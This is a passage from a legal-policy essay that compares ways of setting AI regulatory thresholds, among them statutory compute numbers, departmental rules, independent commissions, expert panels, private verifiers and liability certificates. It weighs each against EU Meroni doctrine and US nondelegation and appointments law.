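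In *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024), two non-profits had asked the Commission for free access to four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel in products that touch the skin. The Commission refused, mainly to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which sell copies. The Court of Justice annulled the refusal because the standards are part of EU law and people have an overriding interest in being able to read them. It did not decide whether copyright protects the standards.

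Free access is harder to defend for some AI tests. Developers can train a model on published questions, after which its score means little, and a detailed test about biological weapons might help someone build one. The EU's law on access to documents has a separate exception for public security, which applies even when there is a public interest in disclosure. The Commission could probably use this exception to withhold dangerous questions, but it would have more trouble withholding ordinary ones just to keep a test useful.

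### Standards, specifications and the code of practice

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended deadline in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in preparation. The delay was one reason why the 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

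The AI Act as adopted in 2024 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if it has requested a standard and the standards bodies refuse, miss the deadline or neglect fundamental rights. It may do this only if no suitable standard is on its way. It must use an implementing act, so a committee of national governments votes on the draft. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, so it apparently could not yet write common specifications for them.

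Developers of general-purpose models rely on a code of practice instead. The AI Office organised the drafting by independent experts, who consulted developers, academics and campaign groups. The Commission published the code in July 2025 and then judged it adequate. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but Meta refused to sign.

| Document | Who writes it | Who gives it legal effect | What a company gains by following it |
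|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | Private standards bodies | The Commission, by citing it | A presumption of compliance |
| Common specification | The Commission | The Commission, after a vote by national governments | A presumption of compliance |
| Code of practice | Independent experts | The Commission, by finding it adequate | A recognised way to show compliance, but no presumption |

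The Commission presents the code as comparable to a harmonised standard, but the European Parliament's researchers point out that only a standard creates a presumption of conformity. Signing the code still has advantages. Christoph notes that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told other developers to expect more requests for information. Developers that don't sign must also show by other adequate means that they comply.

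The EU sets the compute figure that brings a model under the rules, but each developer that signs the code proposes the test results that would oblige it to hold the model back. The developer divides dangerous capabilities into tiers and decides at what point a risk becomes unacceptable. It must justify these choices to the AI Office.

### Whether the EU has outsourced its lawmaking

In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that most of the real rule-making under the Act would happen through standardisation. They worried that private bodies with little experience of fundamental rights would make value-laden choices that few outsiders could influence. For example, an engineer who specifies how often a recruitment system may wrongly reject women also decides how much discrimination the law tolerates. If such a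 standard is part of EU law, as *James Elliott* implies, the *Meroni* objection to giving private bodies wide discretion seems to apply.

Defenders of the system reply that standards are voluntary and have no legal effect until the Commission cites them. In *James Elliott*, the Court relied on the Commission's control to explain why a private text could be EU law, and did not mention *Meroni*. Advocate General Manuel Campos Sánchez-Bordona described the arrangement more candidly, as a controlled delegation of legislative power to a private body.

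Compliance with harmonised standards is voluntary, but a company that departs from one has to prove that its own method meets the legal requirements, which costs money and leaves it unsure whether the method will be accepted. Under the AI Act, providers of some biometric systems may assess their own systems if they apply harmonised standards in full, but otherwise must hire an approved outside assessor. Large companies can afford these costs more easily and are also best able to send engineers to the committees that write the standards.

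The Commission's control over citation is a better but incomplete defence. If the Commission can only accept or refuse a finished text, it is in much the same position as the High Authority in *Meroni*, particularly when refusal would leave companies with no standard. Common specifications improve its position because they let it write its own version, if it has the staff. The legislature postponed the high-risk rules after the standards committees, which had no formal power to delay the law, missed their deadlines. This suggests that the Commission was not ready to write its own version.

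The strength of the objection depends on what the standards body has to decide. If the Commission fixes a maximum rate of dangerous answers and the body specifies how to count them, the body does the sort of technical work that *Meroni* permits. If the Commission asks only for an "acceptable" level of risk, the body has to choose the level. The code of practice is easier to defend against *Meroni* because it creates no presumption of conformity and a developer can refuse to sign, as Meta did. Its weakness is that developers propose their own limits. Uuk summarises an open letter objecting that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what developers declare about themselves, and calling on the EU to build the capacity to check their compute figures and test results.

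## Which designs for an AI threshold body the law allows

The board in the running example decides which AI models are powerful enough to need a licence. A legislature could instead set the threshold itself in statute, or leave it to a department, a commission, a panel of experts, a private certifier, a standards organisation, an EU agency or an international body. All of these bodies can lawfully help to choose the threshold, but the law is much stricter about which of them may make the final decision.

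### A number in the statute

When a legislature sets a threshold in the law itself, such as 10²⁶ operations, the limits on delegation do not apply to that number. California did this in SB 53, which became law in 2025 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure, and the law firm Steptoe (2026) lists both the act and a law amending it as enacted.

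SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but lets them choose which test results would count as dangerous. This is not the kind of private power that the Supreme Court rejected in *Carter Coal*, because each developer sets limits only for itself. But SB 53 doesn't require anyone outside the company to check whether it follows those limits. An earlier version of the bill would have required an annual independent audit, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). Illinois now requires such an audit for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue under SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026.

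The main drawback of a fixed number is that it is slow to revise. Congress could reduce this problem by writing a formula instead. For example, the threshold could be a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run reported to the Commerce Department in the previous year. If that run used 5 × 10²⁷ operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁶. The department would only be finding a fact, which even Justice Neil Gorsuch's stricter test allows. But the formula follows the size of training runs, and better algorithms can make a small run dangerous.

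A statute can also define the threshold in words. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which has not become law. The bill would ban developing or deploying a system whose abilities match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Under *Loper Bright*, judges would decide what that phrase means unless Congress let an agency define it. They might have to decide soon, because AI systems already outperform people at many tasks.

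Letting an agency define the phrase would bring in expertise, but people who break the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. Gorsuch objected in *Gundy* to letting the executive decide whom a criminal law covers, and other justices might share his concern here. Congress would be wise to write a more exact definition for a criminal ban than it would need for a licensing scheme with civil penalties.

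### A department that sets the number by regulation

In the United States, regulation by a department carries the least legal risk if the threshold has to change without a new statute. The closest example is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. The bill starts the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and lets an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise it. The Under Secretary must choose the level "best calculated" to cover models and developers that present catastrophic risk and to exclude those that do not. The bill defines that risk partly by scale, as a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

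A court would almost certainly find an intelligible principle in these instructions. The bill also expressly authorizes the Under Secretary to choose the number, so after *Loper Bright* a judge should mostly ask whether the choice was reasonable. The Under Secretary must review the threshold at least every two years and publish the result with reasons, which makes it harder to neglect.

The Under Secretary can raise the threshold but not lower it. This protects the bill from legal challenge, since a developer can hardly complain about a change that frees it from duties, and no official could stretch the law to cover ordinary software companies. But the Under Secretary must take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the threshold. If a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations could help someone build a biological weapon, Congress would have to pass another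 law to cover it. A better clause would let the Under Secretary raise or lower the threshold, but not below a set floor, perhaps 10²⁵ operations.

The bill also raises a small legal doubt by giving the rule-making power to the Under Secretary by name. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation, so the Under Secretary must be an inferior officer, and *Arthrex* requires that a superior be able to review an inferior officer's final decisions. A challenge would probably fail, because the Secretary could dismiss the Under Secretary at will and *Braidwood* treated that power as strong evidence of control. A sentence allowing the Secretary to reject any regulation would remove the doubt.

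The drawback of this design is political control, and a dispute involving Anthropic shows how such control can work. In June 2026, three days after the company launched its most capable models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, which in practice meant cutting off everyone. Anthropic said the order did not detail the security concern. The government later lifted the restriction after informal negotiations, according to Lawfare. *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (2026), by the law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend, presents the episode as a warning about executive discretion.

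The department had published no threshold from which Anthropic could have known what to expect. A published threshold limits officials as well as developers, and the FRONTIER Act would limit officials further. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the Secretary could halt a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could rest on a preliminary finding but would expire after 45 days, and a final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the same grounds.

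### A commission the President cannot dismiss

In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that an "independent oversight body" license AI, and industry leaders repeatedly endorsed the idea before Congress. Wilf-Townsend concludes that *Slaughter* has ruled out an independent federal agency of this kind. That leaves a commission that only reports to Congress, or perhaps one whose thresholds a Secretary can reject.

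*Slaughter* interprets the President's powers under Article II, so it does not stop a state from protecting its own commissioners from removal by its governor. California came fairly close to creating a state commission. The June 2026 text of SB 813 provided for seven members with four-year terms, who would write standards for auditing AI systems. The governor would have appointed five, and the Attorney General and the president of the state accountancy board, or their representatives, would have filled the other two seats. In response to a complaint about the governor's influence, the bill's author agreed to give the leadership of each legislative chamber one appointment.

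The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the commission's seven members could not know enough about health care, banking, transport and every other field that uses AI, and that the bill left unclear whether the standards would go through the state's normal rule-making procedure, with public comment and judicial review. The first objection is a good reason for the commission to have staff and specialist working groups, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested. The legislature can easily fix the second problem by requiring the normal procedure. It dropped the commission before it passed the bill.

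State-level independence may not last. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, independent auditing and incident reporting, and its sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. An earlier draft from the same sponsors would have restricted state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If Congress overrides the states and cannot create an independent commission, no American public body with binding power over these risks will be independent of the President.

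### An expert panel that a secretary can overrule

Suppose nine scientists vote on the compute threshold, and their figure takes effect after 90 days unless the Secretary of Commerce rejects it. *Braidwood* allows this if the Secretary appoints the scientists and can dismiss them.

A purely advisory panel avoids these requirements. The Sanders and Casar bill would create an advisory board, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary consult expert panels about licences for private verifiers. But if the Secretary ignores an advisory panel, the old threshold stays in force. A binding panel's new threshold would take effect unless the Secretary publicly rejected it, and the Secretary would probably have to give reasons. Congress can set this default without taking away the Secretary's final say.

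The Secretary could still stop the panel from meeting, as Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. did with the Preventive Services Task Force. A deadline for each vote would help, but a lawsuit to enforce it could take a year or more. Congress could instead specify what happens if the panel misses the deadline. For example, the threshold could fall by half, which would give a Secretary who opposed regulation a reason to let the panel vote.

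The Sanders and Casar bill uses a much stronger version of this idea. It would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency is running and has rules and a procedure for reviewing models. An official who wanted to help the industry could not do so by leaving the agency idle. But the same official might rush out weak rules to end the pause, so Congress would have to specify in the statute what the rules must achieve.

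### Private certifiers under a public agency

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, make the most developed case for private regulators of AI. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic. They think governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, but they also object to leaving the rules to industry, because many of the choices are about values and belong to elected governments. Their proposal divides the work as follows:

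1. The government sets the outcome it wants, either as a number, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, or as a principle, such as a "reasonably low" rate of accidents.
2. Private regulators apply for licences by demonstrating that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, and the regulators compete for their business.
4. The government audits the regulators and makes rules to protect the integrity of the market.

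The legal risk depends greatly on how precisely the government sets the limit. Suppose it decides that no model may double the share of novices who complete a dangerous laboratory task. The private regulator then only has to devise a good test for this, and its role might be lawful even under the Meroni doctrine. If the government asks only for a "reasonably low" risk, the private regulator in effect chooses the threshold. An American court might still uphold the arrangement if a public agency could change the regulator's rules, but an EU court would probably find the discretion too wide.

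Hadfield and Clark also expect private regulators to penalise violations, the power on which the federal appeals courts disagree in the horseracing cases. Their proposal is somewhat easier to defend than the horseracing law because regulators would compete, so a developer could leave one it considered unfair. But developers could also look for the most lenient regulator. A careful legislature would leave penalties to the agency, at least those that could close a business.

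The FRONTIER Act mostly follows this advice. It would require a developer that has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". The verifier would have to assess whether the developer's precautions are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This judgment is highly political, so it may seem strange to ask a private firm to make it.

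This design is probably lawful because the verifier's opinion has little legal force of its own. The developer must give the verifier access and reply to its recommendations. The U.S. House bill does not penalize a developer for refusing to follow them, though the Under Secretary may make rules about when corrective action is mandatory. Only public prosecutors can sue, and only the Secretary can halt a model. The Under Secretary approves each verifier's methods in advance, can order a new assessment at any time, and must revoke the licence of a verifier that seriously departs from its plan.

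The sponsors chose private verifiers because they consider them "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). At the state level, Connecticut has set up a pilot programme for state-approved verifiers, according to Wilf-Townsend. The Virginia General Assembly's *CHAPTER 426* requires a legislative commission to study the idea and report by 1 November 2026, and a bill in the Minnesota Legislature would license verifiers there.

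The Trump administration has considered a more powerful private body. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the private regulator of stockbrokers, with the SEC overseeing it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed something similar. In one supporter's version, developers would have to join, and the body would write and enforce binding rules, subject to appeal.

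Zac Morgan of the Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (2026) that FINRA itself violates the Appointments Clause because it enforces federal law without properly appointed officers. The Fifth Circuit rejected a similar argument about the horseracing authority. Morgan's argument would probably fail in a lower court too, though the Supreme Court's growing interest in presidential control makes it less far-fetched.

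Expulsion is a more immediate problem after *Alpine*, which required FINRA to wait for the SEC's review before expelling a firm. The Cato Institute describes a design that would avoid this problem. The private body could investigate a model and recommend withdrawing its certification, but a federal agency would make the final decision on anything that could keep the model off the market.

### When a certificate blocks a lawsuit

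Liability protection is the hardest case because the certifier seems to have no power over anyone. In the usual proposal, a developer volunteers for certification and in return gets some protection from liability if its model injures somebody. The certifier cannot fine the developer or block the model's release.

An early version of SB 813, dated March 2025, would have had the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). If a model was certified when it caused injury or property damage, the defendant would have had a complete defence against all claims except those of intentional misconduct. Each certifier would have written its own plan for judging models, which the Attorney General could approve or reject but not change.

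In the committee's example, a company fits its cars with certified driving software, notices serious safety problems, and sends the cars out anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian. The family could not sue the company or the developer, even if both had been negligent.

A defender of the bill could say that the certifier does not use government power, because the legislature itself would have decided what effect a certificate has, and the certificate would only trigger that effect. Legislatures often limit lawsuits, and in *Currin* the Supreme Court let a rule depend on a vote by private tobacco growers.

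This defence does not fit the pedestrian, who did not volunteer for anything. The certificate would end a claim by someone who had never dealt with the certifier, and normally only a legislature or a court can do that. The certifier's own standard of care would also replace the one a court would have applied. The medical association in *Protz* had a similar power over injured workers it had never dealt with.

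If certification is a complete defence, the pedestrian's side seems to have the better argument. The legislature would have decided that certified developers escape liability, but a private body would have decided how careful they must be, and no official could have corrected it. If Congress passed such a law, it would uncomfortably resemble the original horseracing Act, since in both cases a public official could check a private body's proposal but could not change its policy. A state law would be judged under the state's own constitution, and some state courts are more lenient.

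The answer changes when the certificate decides less. Later proposals gave it a smaller effect or gave officials more control:

| Proposal | Effect of the certificate in court | Public control | Delegation risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct | Attorney General cannot modify the certifier's plan | High |
| SB 813, amendments agreed in April 2025 | Presumption that the developer took due care, which contrary evidence can overcome | Attorney General sets baseline requirements for plans | Moderate |
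| Ohio House Bill 628 | Presumption against liability, which the injured person can rebut | Attorney General can reject material changes to plans | Moderate |
| SB 813 as enacted, September 2026 | Relevant evidence, but not conclusive | State agency sets the criteria for certifiers | Very low |

Under a presumption, a court still hears the injured person's evidence and makes the decision. But the certificate can determine the outcome when that person has little evidence, and the developer often holds the evidence of how an AI model failed, so the details of the presumption matter. According to the Ohio Legislature, the Ohio bill would also require the Attorney General to make regulations under the state's normal procedure. This would strengthen public control over the certifiers.

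In 2025, a coalition of consumer, technology and children's groups objected to the delegation in the original SB 813, arguing that it gave the Attorney General too little direction and the certifiers too much discretion. The coalition also pointed out that a developer would have kept its legal protection while the Attorney General was removing the certifier that had approved its model. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself. Fathom later planned to change the bill, including the type of legal protection, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025).

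The version that became law on 9 September 2026 leaves courts almost nothing to object to. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must set up a system by 2028 for designating verifiers, but no developer has to hire one. If someone sues over a harm, an audit under a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. The state has solved the legal problem partly by giving developers much less reason to seek an audit.

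A legislature that wants a stronger incentive could keep the presumption and have a public agency write the standard of care. The certifier would only test whether the developer met that standard. The agency should also be able to suspend a certificate immediately, and the protection should not cover a company that ignores a danger it discovers later. With these changes, even a fairly strong presumption would probably be lawful.

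The FRONTIER Act protects the verifier, rather than the developer, from most lawsuits. After a catastrophe, victims could sue the verifier only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. The delegation objection is weak because Congress grants the immunity and makes it depend on a licence from a public official. The immunity is more doubtful as policy, because a verifier that is paid by the developer and safe from nearly all lawsuits has little to fear except losing its licence.

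### A private standard that updates itself

A licence rule tied to "the most recent edition" of a private test would face the objection that succeeded in *Protz*. An agency could avoid that objection by adopting each new edition by regulation, but this may be too slow for AI tests.

Congress could shorten the delay by letting a new edition take effect after 60 days unless the agency rejected it. The Supreme Court accepted approval by silence for the telephone fund's figures, though a new AI test involves much more judgment than those figures do. It would help if Congress also required a short public comment period.

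The FRONTIER Act instead lets a licensed verifier revise its tests without a new regulation. An applicant for a licence must explain how it will keep its tests up to date, and the Under Secretary must revoke the licence if technology makes the verifier's methods obsolete. Letting verifiers revise tests is less risky than automatic adoption because a failed test leads to a report and recommendations, not directly to a ban. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into the law.

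Developers could also agree on a threshold without involving the government, which would avoid the limits on delegation. *Governing AI Without Agencies* argues that such self-regulation will be one of the main ways the United States governs AI in the near term, and that antitrust law is its central legal limit. For example, if the largest developers agreed not to buy from or sell to anyone who trained a model above a certain size without their approval, a smaller rival could call the agreement a conspiracy to restrict competition. Public supervision might make the agreement easier to defend, but the limits on delegation would then apply.

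### A separate EU agency or an international body

Under *Meroni*, a separate EU agency could check whether models reach a fixed test score but probably could not choose a compute threshold by itself. The agency could instead draft the threshold for the Commission to adopt, as already happens with technical standards for banks and securities firms.

After the D.C. Circuit's ruling on methyl bromide, American courts would probably treat an international body's threshold as a political commitment until Congress or an agency adopted it. Congress could tell the Commerce Department to propose a matching regulation within 30 days of each international decision and to explain any difference. The department could still refuse, but other countries would know quickly whether the United States intended to follow the decision.

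The Sanders and Casar bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but the published summary does not propose a body with power to set thresholds. Hadfield and Clark suggest looser coordination, in which several countries license the same private regulator. Governments could also recognise one another's tests while keeping their own rules about acceptable risk. This needs no treaty body and raises few questions about delegation, but a country that wanted to attract developers could set a lenient rule.

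### What each cure costs

Any design that delegates the choice of threshold can survive a legal challenge if the right official can reject the result. For each design, the table lists the legal limit most likely to cause problems, the change that would probably satisfy a court, and the main drawback.

| Design | Main legal limit | Change that would cure it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the statute | None on delegation | None needed | Slow revision |
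| US department sets it by regulation | Intelligible principle, and judges' own reading of the statute | State the purpose and expressly give the department the number | Political control |
| Commission protected from dismissal | The President's power to dismiss officers | Let a Secretary reject its decisions, or make it advisory | Loss of independence |
| Expert panel whose figure binds unless a Secretary rejects it | Appointments Clause | Let the Secretary appoint and dismiss the members | The Secretary can replace the members or stop their meetings |
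| Private certifier | Private nondelegation doctrine | Let an agency change its rules and confirm serious penalties | Slower decisions, and a need for public experts |
| Private standard adopted as amended | Private nondelegation doctrine, or the state constitution | Have an agency adopt or reject each edition | Delay after each edition |
| Separate EU agency | Meroni doctrine | Have the Commission adopt the agency's draft | Control by the Commission |
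| International body | Its decisions are not American law | Have Congress or an agency adopt each decision | Delay, and differences between countries |

Slow revision is the easiest of these drawbacks to reduce. Deadlines, formulas and approval by silence can speed up a decision without changing who is responsible for it. They work less well if the responsible official has no staff to study the proposal, because approval by silence then lets it take effect without the official having considered it.

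Political control is harder to deal with because, since *Slaughter*, the Constitution comes close to requiring it for binding federal decisions. Wilf-Townsend argues that this strengthens the case for private verifiers, because the President cannot dismiss their managers. A long licence could protect the managers further. Even when the government overrules a verifier, the verifier's findings would help outsiders judge whether the government had a good reason. Wilf-Townsend accepts that complete independence is neither possible nor desirable, since the public needs some control over such an important industry.

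The argument is persuasive about information but weaker about thresholds, because a private body that the government could not overrule would probably be unlawful. Verifiers can make it embarrassing for a Secretary to choose a bad threshold, but they cannot stop the Secretary from choosing it.

Private bodies may also lose their independence gradually. The Cato Institute (2026) describes how the SEC came to control more and more of what private securities regulators do. The institute considers some of that control justified because these bodies can punish firms and shut them out of the market. An AI certifier with similar powers would probably also come under increasing government control. Legislators who want it to stay quick and independent should therefore give it less to decide.

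A certifier's independence from the government is also of limited value if it depends on the companies it examines. Wilf-Townsend cites a study by Esther Duflo and colleagues in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically underreported pollution. When auditors were instead assigned at random, paid fixed fees from a common fund and monitored more closely, their reports became more accurate and pollution fell. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to be independent of the AI industry but would still let developers hire them. If the Under Secretary assigned verifiers and paid them from a common fund, their findings would be more trustworthy, and a court would have more evidence that a public agency was in charge.
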